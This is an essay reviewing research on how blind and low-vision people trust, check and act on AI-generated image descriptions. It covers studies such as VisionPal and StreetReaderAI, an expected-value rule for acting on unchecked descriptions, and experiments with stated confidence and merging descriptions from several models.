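Someone who hears 30 descriptions a day and checks each one with two more photos, at 20 seconds per photo, would spend 20 minutes a day checking and catch mainly the errors that come from bad pictures. Longer answers take longer to check, because a listener can't glance back at one line. In *Finding the Signal in the Noise*, blind users who followed AI instructions for computer problems had to carry out each step, listen to the screen reader's response and often go back to make sure nothing had broken. One user repeated some steps two or three times in case they had missed something, but the instructions were wrong.

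Some checks expose private information. Using a second app usually sends the photo to a second company, and a volunteer who reads out a letter learns what is in it. One of Alharbi and colleagues' interviewees asked his or her father where to point the camera on a utility bill, so that the app could read the amount due without capturing the account number. This caution can fade. One of Dey and colleagues' interviewees had been wary of photographing things like cards but now did it more because "convenience kind of wins", though still with some concern.

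Asking people for help can be awkward. Tang and colleagues' interviewees hesitated to call a volunteer through Be My Eyes after spending time on the AI's answer, partly because the quality of help varied. One woman said people sometimes assumed she could do very little because of her age, and described everything when she wanted one small detail. Using a phone around other people can also be uncomfortable. Another woman felt it would be odd to ask her phone what kind of drink she had when the people around her could tell her.

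Asking a sighted person to check a description also reduces the independence that the app provides. A woman in the diary study used the app to find out whether a pair of glasses was her husband's sunglasses or her own old reading glasses, and was glad not to have to call him. Calling him to confirm the answer would have made the app unnecessary.

People choose which descriptions to check. Hong and Kacorri asked their 12 participants about each camera app they used regularly. That gave 20 cases, and in nine of them the participant never checked the results. For a master's thesis, *Når generativ AI fejler* ("When generative AI fails"), Paasch (2025) studied six blind Danish users of Be My AI. Paasch found that their trust varied with the function they were using, the situation and the consequences of a mistake, and that they combined tools to make up for the app's limits. One of Sakib and colleagues'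 interviewees double-checks medicine but doesn't care whether a can of soda is Coke or Pepsi.

This is a sensible use of limited time, but Dey and colleagues point out that it requires users to know in advance which answers will matter. A man who reads a jar's label for his own dinner has little reason to check the line about nuts. If he serves the rest of the sauce to a guest a week later, he may remember the answer but forget that he never checked it.

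## Does users' trust match how often the descriptions are right?

People who rarely check an app's descriptions still form an opinion of the app. To find out whether that opinion is sound, researchers have to collect users' ratings and compare the app's answers with the pictures. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues did both in their VisionPal study. The study provides the fullest evidence on everyday use, but it covers only GPT-4o from October to December 2024.

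### Trust and errors in VisionPal

The 20 participants used VisionPal for two weeks and photographed whatever they liked. Thirteen were blind and seven had low vision, and all had experience with Seeing AI or Be My AI. The researchers told them to use the app as much as they felt comfortable, but not to make critical decisions based only on its answers. For each photo, GPT-4o gave a one-sentence description, and the user could then ask questions. Afterwards, the user filled in a short survey that included a question about how much they trusted the information.

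Participants used the app 551 times and rated 446 of those uses.

| Rating | Meaning | Number of uses |
|---:|---|---:|
| 1 | Not at all trustworthy | 14 |
| 2 | Slightly trustworthy | 12 |
| 3 | Somewhat trustworthy | 150 |
| 4 | Trustworthy | 161 |
| 5 | Extremely trustworthy | 109 |

The 20 VisionPal participants gave an average trust rating of 3.76, a little below "trustworthy". SceneScout's ten users gave an average of 3.5, on a scale with different labels. Three of the VisionPal participants supplied more than a quarter of the ratings, so they affected the average more than the woman who rated only four uses. Another 105 uses went unrated, which could have raised the average if people tended to skip the survey when an answer had annoyed them.

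The researchers compared the first descriptions with the photos and found no hallucinations in 91.8% of the descriptions. They then checked how VisionPal handled 549 follow-up questions that could be answered from the photos. It gave answers that included something false to 122 of them (22.2%) and no answer to 81, because it declined, ignored the question or had a technical fault. Of the 468 answers it did give, 26% included something false, which is the more useful figure for someone deciding whether to believe an answer they have just heard.

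The 26% excludes responses to 77 questions that the researchers judged unanswerable, for example because the photo was too blurred. VisionPal gave confident answers about illegible text, so the share of all its answers with unsupported content was probably higher.

Questions about text and graphics, such as labels and letters, had the worst results. The table separates them from the rest.

| Result | Text and graphics | All other questions | Total |
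|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Right, or incomplete but with nothing false | 64 | 282 | 346 |
| Partly or wholly false | 54 | 68 | 122 |
| Declined | 28 | 31 | 59 |
| Ignored or failed | 10 | 12 | 22 |
| Total | 156 | 393 | 549 |
| False share of the answers given | 46% | 19% | 26% |

The researchers give the error rate for text as 34.6%, or 54 of all 156 questions. But nearly half of the answers VisionPal did give about text contained an error. Many of the errors were small, such as a wrong address, a wrong cooking time or a medicine dose of 200 mg instead of 100 mg. A blind user would have little reason to doubt any of these, and a wrong dose could harm them.

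The error rate for location questions was 31.8%, but participants asked only 21 of them, so this is about seven wrong answers. With so few questions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 55%.

The first descriptions were probably more accurate because the model could choose what to mention. It can describe a photo as "a box of tablets on a kitchen counter" and be right without reading the box. If the user then asks about the dose, the model has to read the small print. Each user gave only one trust rating for the whole exchange, so a correct description of the box and a wrong dose got the same rating.

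The lowest trust ratings typically came from people who discovered a mistake immediately, by acting on the answer or asking a sighted person. One woman gave a low rating after VisionPal told her the wrong place for a button on a car stereo. So did the man whose friend found blue mould on cheese that VisionPal had described as free of it. Participants also gave low ratings more often for reading than for other goals, which fits the high error rate for text. But the researchers attribute the low ratings for reading to inconsistent reading and unpredictable refusals, both of which a blind user can notice without knowing what the label says.

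One participant gradually stopped cross-checking VisionPal's answers because they kept proving accurate. Trust should develop this way if the later questions are like the earlier ones, but it is risky if she came to trust VisionPal on rooms and clothes and then relied on it for cooking instructions.

### Did better descriptions earn more trust?

Gonzalez also led an earlier diary study, which used a Microsoft captioning model that could not answer questions. Comparing its results with those for VisionPal gives some idea of whether users' trust rises as the technology improves.

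| Measure | Microsoft model (2024 study) | GPT-4o (VisionPal) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average trust | 2.43 out of 4 | 3.76 out of 5 |
| Average satisfaction | 2.76 out of 5 | 4.13 out of 5 |
| Descriptions with the top accuracy score | 32% | 92% |

The trust ratings are not directly comparable. The 2024 scale had four options, from "not at all" to "to a great extent", with no neutral option, and the researchers designed it to measure whether people were willing to act on a description. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues convert VisionPal's 3.76 to 3.07 out of 4, which suggests a substantial rise. The conversion assumes that people use the two sets of labels the same way, which nobody has tested.

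Satisfaction is a better comparison because both studies used the same five options, and it rose by more than a point. The accuracy scores measure different things. In 2024 the researchers scored how well a description matched what a sighted person would see, so leaving out something important could lower the score. For VisionPal they counted only hallucinations. Even so, it seems very likely that GPT-4o described photos much better than the older model, and that people trusted it more for that reason.

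The 2024 study also found a clear statistical link between how accurate a description was and how much participants trusted it, so they could tell good descriptions from bad ones to some extent. Conditions were unusually favorable for this, because most of their photos showed familiar places, some were deliberate tests of the app, and the old model's mistakes were often glaring. Participants gave 32% of the old model's descriptions the lowest trust rating, compared with 3% of VisionPal's.

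A high trust rating for a wrong description can also be reasonable. One woman in the 2024 study photographed a church pew, got a description of a wood cabinet with a "white device" on it, and rated her trust in it 3 out of 4. She had worked out that the cabinet was the shelf on the pew and the device was a sheet of paper with the sermon notes, which she could do only because she knew she was in a church. She believed the wood and the colour but not the word "device". A researcher who only compared ratings with accuracy would wrongly record this as overtrust.

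### How well do people spot errors when they try?

In their test with 15 groceries, Hong and Kacorri asked 12 blind people to decide whether each of a recognition app's answers was right. The participants caught only about half of the app's mistakes. Neither diary study asked participants to make this judgment. The table shows what the average participant in the grocery test did with the labels from 30 tries.

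| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---:|---:|
| Right labels | 21.8 | 0.8 |
| Wrong labels | 3.7 | 3.2 |

Participants did better than guessing. They rejected nearly half of the wrong labels but only about 4% of the right ones. As a result, about 14% of the labels they accepted were wrong, compared with 23% of all the labels they heard.

Their confidence was much less informative. They felt certain or very certain about 90% of the right labels they accepted, but also about 84% of the wrong ones. If a participant had acted only on labels that she accepted and felt certain about, roughly 14% of those labels would still have been wrong, so considering her confidence would have given her almost no extra protection.

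Participants went through the groceries twice. The second time, they were less certain about their judgements, whether right or wrong. One woman said the app had given her different information about the same items, so she no longer knew whether to trust it. Although they were less certain, participants caught no more errors than before. They also decided faster, taking 4.2 seconds on average instead of 6.8.

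Most participants did not realise how many errors they had missed. Eight of the 12 disagreed that errors were hard to identify. Participants did catch some errors, such as when the app called a can of diced tomatoes chicken broth but the contents felt too solid. One participant realised that the app had wrongly labelled a can of sparkling water as apricot only when it gave a second, similar can the same label, and she would probably have counted the first label as correct otherwise.

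Hong and Kacorri also asked participants how often they encountered errors in the camera apps they used in daily life. In 13 of the 20 cases, each covering one person's use of one app, participants answered rarely, very rarely or never. Hong and Kacorri point out that people can report only the errors they notice, so errors may be more common than these answers suggest. One participant said of Seeing AI, "If it's wrong, I wouldn't know." Another remembered sighted people pointing out errors she had missed.

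Several of the groceries felt identical, which made the test harder. A person would do much better at telling a tin of tomatoes from a bag of crisps. The app also gave only a short label, whereas a user given a longer description may reject one false claim and accept another.

### High trust in an AI guide to streets

Froehlich and colleagues asked the 11 blind users of StreetReaderAI to rate the accuracy of its information from 1 to 7. The median rating was 6 after they investigated places and 5.5 after they explored routes.

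These ratings alone don't show that people trusted the AI too much. The AI, a version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, gave wrong answers to only 3.9% of questions, so a rating of 6 out of 7 seems fair. The ratings also covered street names and nearby businesses, which came from Google's map data and were more reliable than the AI's descriptions.

The tasks give better evidence. The researchers asked each participant 20 questions about a bus stop, a playground and a Mexican restaurant that they had investigated with StreetReaderAI. Participants answered about 93% correctly, and every mistake came from the AI. For example, it wrongly told several people that the restaurant had no bike rack, and they repeated this in their answers. We can't tell how firmly participants believed these answers, because the researchers had told them to use StreetReaderAI whenever they didn't know something.

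In 20 of its 32 wrong answers, the AI said something was absent when it was there. These false denials are particularly hard to catch because a user who is told there is no bench has no reason to look for one, whereas a user who is told about a bench that doesn't exist may find out when they go to sit on it. One participant did seek confirmation, but from the same AI, asking, "Just to confirm, there is no bike rack along the sidewalk?"

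Several participants knew how little they could judge the tool's accuracy. One said it seemed pretty accurate, "but I don't have vision so I don't really know". Another had heard no hallucinations "as far as I know". He was also impressed by how few questions the AI seemed unable to answer. Answering most questions is a poor sign of accuracy, because a model that guesses will answer more questions than one that leaves uncertain ones unanswered.

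People caught errors when they had a second source. The AI told one man that there was no Mexican restaurant nearby, but as he turned his viewpoint, he heard one named in the list of places from Google Maps. He concluded that the AI had got confused. Participants made little use of other safeguards. The researchers taught everyone which key gave the date of each photograph, but only a few participants later said they had considered the photographs' age.

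### Why mistakes leave trust intact

A mistake can lower a user's trust only if she notices it and blames the app. Suppose an app gives 100 answers and 20 are wrong. The user notices half of the errors, as in the grocery test, and blames her own photography for half of those. She blames the app for only five errors, so she believes it is right 95% of the time, although it is right only 80% of the time. Her reasoning is sensible given what she knows, and more experience won't correct her estimate, because she will keep missing and excusing the same share of errors.

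Sakib and colleagues call the second step "self-blame bias". When an app made an unimportant mistake, the people they interviewed often blamed their own lighting or camera angle. "It's garbage in, garbage out," one of them said. The researchers argue that this habit protects the model from scrutiny, because users assume that the model works and their picture was bad. They interviewed only six people, so we don't know how common the habit is. *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (2026), a paper on a map that uses sound and vibration, also reports the habit, citing earlier research.

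Users often have good reason to blame the photo for a wrong answer. In the 2024 diary study, 64% of the photos had poor lighting, and only about half showed their subject completely. A user who improves the lighting may well get a better answer. But she may also conclude that a good photo guarantees a right answer, and then trust the model when it misreads a sharp photo. Poor lighting also doesn't explain why the model gave a definite answer when it couldn't read a label, instead of asking for another picture.

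*I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* cites a study in which some visually impaired people said that if a navigation aid made a mistake, they would put it away without deciding whether the aid was at fault. This protects them from further mistakes, but they also lose the aid's correct directions and don't learn when to trust it.

Habits from older tools may also keep users from noticing errors. Some of Hong and Kacorri's interviewees never checked their apps because they found errors easy to spot, especially in text. Older text recognition tends to turn a bad photo into garbled words, which a listener can hear, while a multimodal model is more likely to produce a fluent sentence with a wrong number in it. Someone who has learned over several years that errors sound like nonsense could reasonably but wrongly take a fluent answer as a sign that the photo was good. No study has tested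 this explanation, but it fits the kinds of errors VisionPal made.

### Cautious people who accept wrong answers

Many blind users say they are wary of AI. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), a study of blind and low-vision software professionals, quotes one who thought blind people were "probably least able to tell" when AI was hallucinating. He also worried about looking stupid at work if he missed an error in an AI's analysis of computer logs. Dey and colleagues describe their interviewees' attitude as "calibrated skepticism". The interviewees do seem skeptical, but nobody checked how often their tools were right, so the interviews can't show whether their skepticism was calibrated.

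This wariness doesn't always lead to checking. In 16 of Hong and Kacorri's 20 cases, the person agreed that they cared about the app's mistakes, but in nine of the 20 they never checked its results. Instructions not to base critical decisions on VisionPal alone didn't stop its users from asking it to identify medicines, confirm doses and look for allergens. They may have checked those answers elsewhere before acting, so this doesn't prove that they relied on the app too much.

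People's caution can be sincere even when they don't act on it. They usually express it about AI in general, but they have to accept or reject one claim at a time. A man can believe that his app is wrong a quarter of the time and still accept "100 mg", because nothing about that answer sounds wrong. To act on his general belief, he would have to doubt every answer equally, and then the app would be of little use to him.

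An average trust rating can't show whether users avoid this problem. Suppose three users each rate the same 100 answers, of which 74 are right and 26 contain something false, as in VisionPal.

| User | Average rating for right answers | Average rating for false answers | Overall average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Trusts all answers equally | 3.76 | 3.76 | 3.76 |
| Doubts the false ones | 4.38 | 2.00 | 3.76 |
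| Finds the false ones more convincing | 3.50 | 4.50 | 3.76 |

All three have the same average as VisionPal's participants. The second user is excellent at telling right answers from wrong ones. The third would do better by believing the answers he doubts most. This could happen if wrong answers tended to be more detailed or definite than right ones.

The average trust rating doesn't show whether users are well calibrated either, because people may mean different things by "trustworthy". Some might call an app trustworthy only if it made at most one mistake in a hundred, and others might use the word for any app that is more helpful than having no description. So although the average of 3.76 is 69% of the way from 1 to 5, and 74% of VisionPal's answers had no false content, the similarity of those percentages doesn't show that trust matched accuracy. To measure calibration, researchers would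 have to ask users how many answers out of ten they expected to be right.

Ratings also mix accuracy with usefulness. A man on a plane asked VisionPal about the buttons above his seat. The answer was inaccurate but still helped him begin to make sense of them, and he said that this kind of information could be "really life-changing". *Beyond Alternative Text* (2026), a paper on making scientific documents accessible, draws on the VisionPal results to argue that researchers should consider separately how helpful an answer seems, whether it is correct and how easily the user can check it.

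Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues conclude that trust "does not always align with correctness", and their examples support this. They break the trust ratings down by users' goals and locations, but not by whether the answers were right. Their records include both the ratings and the scored answers, so they could compare average trust in exchanges with and without false answers. If the two averages were nearly the same, VisionPal's users were mostly unable to tell which answers to doubt.

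## When is it reasonable to act on an unchecked description?

People who can't tell which answers are wrong can decide whether to act on one by comparing what they would gain if it is right with what they would lose if it is wrong. A blind woman who takes a can from the fridge and hears her app say "Diet Coke" can open it without much thought, even if the app misreads one can in ten. If the same app reads her the dose on a packet of tablets, she should ask somebody to check the packet before she takes any.

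### A simple rule

Call the probability that the description is right *p*. If she acts on it and it is right, she gains a benefit *B*. If it is wrong, she suffers a loss *L*. She measures both against doing nothing, which counts as zero. On average, acting is then worth

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*L*,

which is above zero when *p* is greater than *L*/(*L* + *B*). If the loss would be as large as the benefit, the description has to be right more than half the time. If the loss would be nine times as large, it has to be right more than 90% of the time.

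She can also check the description first. If a check always shows whether the description is right, she acts only on right descriptions, and checking is worth *pB* − *c*, where *c* is the burden of the check in time, effort or embarrassment. Checking is better than acting unchecked when *c* is less than (1 − *p*)*L*, the average loss that the check prevents, and better than doing nothing when *c* is less than *pB*.

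Doctors have reasoned this way since the 1970s. *The threshold model revisited* describes Pauker and Kassirer's version, in which a doctor treats a patient if the probability of disease is above a threshold that depends on the good and harm the treatment could do.

The table applies the rule to the drink and the tablets, with *p* = 0.9 and *c* = 2 in both cases. The units are arbitrary, and the numbers are invented.

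| | Soft drink | Medicine |
|---|---:|---:|
| Benefit if right (*B*) | 1 | 10 |
| Loss if wrong (*L*) | 1 | 1,000 |
| How often the description must be right | 50% | 99% |
| Average result of acting unchecked | 0.8 | −91 |
| Average result of checking first | −1.1 | 7 |
| Result of doing nothing | 0 | 0 |

Someone who uses an app to identify a drink and a medicine should open the drink on the app's description alone but check the medicine. Even if the app is equally accurate for both and she trusts it equally, she has good reason to treat them differently because a mistake about the medicine could do more harm.

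A check that reduces the payoff by 2 can never be worthwhile for a drink that is worth 1, but an easier check can be. If shaking or feeling the can reduces the payoff by only 0.05, checking is worth 0.85, slightly more than opening it straight away. For the medicine, checking is the best choice whenever *p* is between 0.2 and 0.998. Below that range the description is too unreliable to use, and above it an error is too unlikely to justify the check. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes two similar thresholds for doctors, who do nothing below the first, order a test between the two and treat without testing above the second.

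Most checks that blind people can make alone are far from perfect. Participants in Hong and Kacorri's grocery test caught about half of the app's mistakes. If a check of the medicine catches only half of the wrong readings, it is worth 9 − 50 − 2 = −43, so she would do better to leave the tablets alone. The check is worth making only if it catches at least 93% of wrong readings. A second photo probably won't catch that many, but a pharmacist should.

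### When no check is available

If she can't check the description, she can only act on it or do nothing. The drink is still worth opening, but she should leave the medicine alone unless the app is right more than 99% of the time. Doctors face the same choice when they have no more tests to run, and *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* defines a "therapeutic threshold" for that situation. The paper adds that the threshold varies with how much weight the doctor and the patient give to each risk, so two reasonable people can disagree about the same case.

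She can almost never confirm from her own experience that an app is right 99% of the time. To rule out an error rate above 1% with 95% confidence, she would need to check about 300 labels without finding a mistake, or about 600 if she notices only half of the mistakes. For the drink, where the threshold is 50%, five correct labels in a row would be enough.

People sometimes feel they have to act on a description they cannot check. *Accessing Passersby Proxemic Signals through a Head-Worn Camera* (2021) tested a wearable system that tells blind people about others nearby and how far away they are. Seven participants said they had no guaranteed way to verify its estimates. One said that unless someone else was there to hear the output and judge it, "I had to depend on it." A user can ignore a distance estimate, but depending on the system is harder to avoid when they have to decide whether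 to speak to someone who may not be there.

### One claim or the whole description

The rule needs a probability for whatever the user is going to act on, which may be one claim or several. Jain and colleagues rated 72% of SceneScout's sentences correct. If errors were independent, the chance that an eight-sentence description was right throughout would be 0.72⁸, or about 7%. (The earlier estimate of one in seven gave the benefit of the doubt to sentences that the researchers could not judge.)

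| Sentences that must all be right | Chance |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 72% |
| 2 | 52% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 8 | 7% |

Someone who refused to act on any description that might contain a mistake would therefore act on almost none. But people seldom need all eight sentences to be right. A man who wants to know whether a bus stop has a shelter needs only the sentence about the shelter, not the one about the colour of the building behind it. If he would lose as much by acting on a wrong description as he would gain by acting on a right one, he can reasonably rely on one sentence. A plan that depends on two sentences is barely reasonable, and one that depends on three is not.

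Assuming that errors are independent is pessimistic, because they tend to cluster. If they all fell in the same descriptions, up to 72% of descriptions could be entirely right. The true figure is between this and the figure for independent errors. Error rates also differ between kinds of claim, so an error rate for claims about bus shelters would help the man more than one for sentences in general.

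A user can also act on a less specific claim than the tool's description. Participants who wore the head-mounted camera said that even when its estimates were off, they learned that "there was somebody [at least]". A person who only wants to avoid walking into people can use that and ignore the estimated distance, but should want more accurate estimates before approaching someone to shake hands.

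### How people decide in practice

Blind people's attitudes to errors seem to depend on the consequences. *Embracing Errors* (Abdolrahmani, Easley and colleagues, 2017) examined how the context of use affects blind people's acceptance of mistakes by navigation aids. Alharbi and colleagues cite it for the worry that an app will mislabel a bathroom sign in an unfamiliar building. Walking into the wrong bathroom rarely injures anyone, but it can be humiliating, and *L* has to include that. The loss also depends on who is around, so the same mistake matters less in an empty building than in a new employer's office.

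An earlier survey on the same question, *Not All Errors are Created Equal* (2016), asked 41 blind people how they expected to react to three types of error in an indoor navigation aid. How acceptable they found an error varied with its type and with the social and physical setting. These answers are predictions about imagined situations, so they show that people think about consequences but not that they act accordingly. Both works predate multimodal models by several years, although this matters less for a question about stakes than for one about accuracy.

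Checking can be embarrassing too. *Touvigation* (2026), a paper on a system that guides blind and low-vision people to objects in unfamiliar rooms, quotes a participant who found that "groping around in front of colleagues felt rather awkward and unpleasant". Feeling for an object is much less awkward for this person at home, so it can be reasonable to act on a description at work without checking it, even if they would check the same description at home.

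People with some sight may be able to check a description with just a glance. *NavSight in the Wild* (2026) studied people with low vision who used a phone app that highlights objects outdoors. All of them noticed recognition errors by comparing the highlighting with what they could see. One found that the app had marked a drink bottle on the ground as a pole and missed a bench nearby. Under the rule, people who can check this easily should check nearly everything that matters even slightly, but a totally blind person using the same kind of tool should not try to check as much.

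The 2025 survey behind the American Foundation for the Blind's *The AI Quagmire* (2026) collected cases in which the stakes were high. Hanuschock and Silverman (2026), in *Innovation for Access*, analysed its answers from 622 Americans who use AI to describe pictures or read text, 290 of them blind or with low vision. One person used AI to read and complete tax forms that did not work with a screen reader. The output contained "some very incorrect information" that would have led to serious filing mistakes, but the person checked it with a human first. The rule recommends doing this when an error could cause a large loss and checking is practical.

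Another participant's AI tool gave instructions to chew tablets when the medicine was in a tube. "Luckily, this was an obvious error," the participant wrote, and resolved to stop using AI for such tasks and to confirm with a human. Giving up on a whole kind of task after one mistake is sensible when the stakes are this high. If a tool were right 99% of the time, a person who read ten labels with it would have about a 10% chance of encountering any mistakes. One mistake in the first ten labels is therefore fair evidence that the tool falls short of the standard for medicine, though it is very little help in deciding whether to trust the tool with soft drinks.

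These two people caught the errors in time, but others did not. Among the blind and low-vision users, 61 (21%) said that a mistake in an AI description had hurt them, compared with 29 of the 332 sighted users (9%). Hanuschock and Silverman suggest that this is because blind users can't confirm a description by looking, and because some use descriptions for riskier things, such as financial and medical information. Frequency probably matters too, because about half of the blind and low-vision users got AI descriptions at least once a day, compared with 9% of the sighted users. The figures don't show whether a single description is riskier for a blind user, and they leave out any harm that people never traced to a description.

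The survey also found that 60% of users would rather have an AI tool read sensitive text than ask a human reader, if the tool neither saved nor shared the pictures. For these people, asking someone else to check the AI's reading gives up some of the privacy that made the tool attractive. That may be worth it for a tax form, but perhaps not for a personal letter.

### Where the rule falls short

Users don't know *p*, yet only 4% of the 622 people in the survey said they were unsure how accurate the descriptions were. Among disabled users, 68% thought the descriptions mostly or extremely accurate, compared with 59% of nondisabled users. Of the 458 disabled users, 290 were blind or had low vision, so the higher ratings may partly reflect mistakes they didn't notice.

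A wrong estimate of *p* does no harm if the stakes are clearly low or clearly high. Suppose a woman thinks her app is right 95% of the time when it is right only 80% of the time. She will still be right to open the drink and to refuse to take the medicine unchecked. She will go wrong when the loss from acting on a wrong description is between 4 and 19 times the benefit of acting on a right one. An unchecked description of a bus stop might save her ten minutes if it is right and lose her an hour if it is wrong. She expects to save six and a half minutes on average by acting on it, but she will lose four. Hanuschock and Silverman recommend that developers give users appropriate expectations of what a model can do, to prevent overreliance in areas such as transport safety and medical information. An error rate for each kind of task would help most with decisions like the one about the bus stop.

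She doesn't know *B* and *L* exactly either. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* describes the same problem in medical decisions, where costs and benefits are often hard to quantify. The rule can still work with very rough estimates. In the medicine example, checking is better than acting unchecked for any loss above 20, so she doesn't need to know whether the loss is 100 or 100,000.

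Hidden stakes are a more serious problem. The man with the jar of sauce might put both the benefit and the loss at 1 because he is only making his own dinner. If there is also a 1% chance that he will serve the sauce to a guest with an allergy, and a mistake then would mean a loss of 1,000, the average loss from a mistake rises from 1 to about 11. The app then has to be right 92% of the time instead of 50%, so 90% accuracy is no longer enough. He can't make this correction if he doesn't think of the guest.

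The rule also counts doing nothing as zero, but doing nothing is sometimes harmful. Suppose the woman needs the medicine tonight, and missing it counts as −200. If she can't reach anyone, relying on the app and taking the medicine has an average result of −91, which is better than −200. The app now has to be right only 79% of the time for taking the medicine to be the better choice. Doctors also weigh the harm of not treating, according to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*. They may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want near certainty before starting chemotherapy. Few people with a working phone should have to rely on an app alone to identify a medicine, since they can call a sighted volunteer through Be My Eyes.

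A description of a street in another city is harder to check. Jain and colleagues note that blind people currently rely on friends, family or mobility instructors to interpret street photographs for them. For someone who has none of these people to ask and would otherwise stay at home, the benefit of a correct description includes the trip itself. Descriptions that are right 72% of the time may be well worth using to decide whether to go, as long as the traveller doesn't also rely on them when stepping into the road.

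## Does showing uncertainty improve reliance or only lower trust?

Users rarely know how likely a description is to be right, which is what they most need to know before acting on it. An app could show a confidence level for each description, so that users could act on the confident ones and check the doubtful ones. This helps only if the descriptions marked doubtful are mostly wrong. If correct descriptions are marked doubtful as often as wrong ones, users will trust all descriptions less and disregard true ones along with false ones.

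### Captions that stated their own odds

For *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images* (2017), MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues gave six blind Twitter users 14 tweets with pictures. Microsoft software had generated the captions, which included statements of confidence such as "I'm 98% sure that's" or "I'm not really sure but I think". The researchers explained these phrases and warned that some captions would be wrong. Four of the 14 captions were completely wrong.

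The participants believed many of the wrong captions anyway. In one tweet, Hillary Clinton promised to prove wrong those who thought the country's best days were behind it. The picture showed her walking onto a stage, but the caption, which included a low-confidence warning, described a man doing a skateboard trick at night. One woman decided that an older man on a skateboard would fit the message. She had said she trusted the captions only 50% and normally asked her daughter before sharing a picture, yet she would probably have shared this one. Another tweet asked why Italy wasn't kinder to gay people and showed two copies of Michelangelo's David. Its caption mentioned a person with a tennis racquet, and a participant suggested that the tennis player might be gay.

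A mismatch between a caption and its tweet is one of the few signs of error that a blind reader can notice, but these readers found reasons for the mismatch instead of doubting the caption. One of them called the confidence statements the least useful thing he had heard, because he already knew that a computer had written the captions.

MacLeod and colleagues then tested whether different wording would make people more sceptical. They recruited 100 blind and visually impaired Twitter users online and showed each ten tweets, with the confidence stated in one of four ways.

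| | In words | In numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being right | "I'm really confident that's …" | "There's an 80% chance that's …" |
| Chance of being wrong | "There's a small chance I could be wrong, but I think that's …" | "There's a 20% chance I'm wrong, but I think that's …" |

Four of the captions fitted their tweets well, four fitted badly and two were in between. When a caption fitted badly, people who heard the chance that it was wrong trusted it less (1.8 out of 3) than people who heard the chance that it was right (2.0). They also found it less helpful for understanding the picture (3.4 against 3.8 out of 5). When a caption fitted well, which chance people heard made no difference to trust, but those who heard the chance that it was wrong found it slightly more helpful. Overall trust in the system did not differ significantly between the groups, and it did not matter whether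 the chance was given in words or numbers.

This is close to what a designer would want, because people became more doubtful about the suspicious captions without losing trust in the others. But the effect was small, and the new wording also did not lower trust in well-fitting captions that were wrong. One of these described a bear swimming where the picture showed two otters, and another wrongly described broccoli on a plate of pasta with pesto.

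The odds could also be badly wrong. The software gave a 98% chance that a picture showed a horse in a green field, but the picture showed an alligator on a golf course. Some participants therefore heard "There's no way I'm wrong about this" before a false caption. The wordings differed in strength too. For the least certain captions, some people heard "I'm only sort of confident" while others heard "I have absolutely no idea but my best guess is". The blunter warning may explain the difference in trust as much as the mention of error does.

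### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

A stated confidence is more useful if it rises and falls with accuracy. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, examined how well readers can tell how uncertain a language model is. A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, which researchers can read even when the model's wording does not show it. In the study, 301 participants in the United States read answers to exam and trivia questions and estimated the chance that each was right. The study used no pictures and did not specifically recruit blind people.

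The researchers measured discrimination as how often a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Assigning confidence at random would score 50%.

| Model and type of question | Model's own probabilities | People's estimates |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 78% | 59% |

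The models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but people reading the explanations could tell them apart little better than chance. They also tended to overestimate the answers' accuracy.

In further experiments, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied in length. People's estimates were higher when the wording was more certain. They also had more confidence in longer explanations, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

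Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. For these responses, people were better calibrated and better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. This only simulated a well-designed system, because the same people had also seen many responses with mismatched wording.

On the multiple-choice questions, people gave their own answer after seeing the model's. Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved their estimates but did not make these answers more accurate. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know a better one. When they changed the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model had been right on 39% of the same questions.

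A blind woman whose app warns that it may have misread a dose has the same difficulty, since she still doesn't know the correct dose. But she can leave the tablets alone or call a pharmacist, while the people in the experiment had to choose an answer. Warnings should therefore improve reliance more when users can wait or ask someone than when they have to act immediately.

Developers may be able to produce better warnings than the ones models write. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple decoder could read well-calibrated information about accuracy from a model's internal states, even when nobody asked the model about its confidence. It also found that the confidence the model stated in words was almost unrelated to this information.

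Badly placed hedges can do as much harm as good. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested hedges, 69% of which fell on actual errors. People's acceptance of those errors fell from 57% to 41%, but their acceptance of correct statements hedged by mistake fell from 87% to 49%. So for every 100 hedges, people would accept about 11 fewer errors but also about 12 fewer correct statements. The differences for this kind of hedge were not statistically significant, so the true balance could be better or worse. Still, a system may mostly just lower trust even if two-thirds of its hedges fall on errors.

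### Nine descriptions of one photo

Developers who build on a commercial model often can't read its internal confidence, but they can ask several models the same question and see where the answers differ. Some blind users already do this by hand with two apps. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, built a prototype that does it automatically. ("MLLM" is short for multimodal large language model.)

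The prototype sends a photo and a question three times each to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which gives nine descriptions. Gemini 2.5 Pro then splits these into single claims and groups claims about the same thing. It writes a merged description that includes the variants, such as a coffee table with a top of "marble or glass or wood", and gives the number of responses behind each. It also writes a shorter summary of what the models' descriptions agree on, where they disagree and which details came from only one model. For one photo of a room, the summary showed that all the models' descriptions included a small table, but that the main piece of furniture was a bed in Claude's and an armchair or couch in Gemini's.

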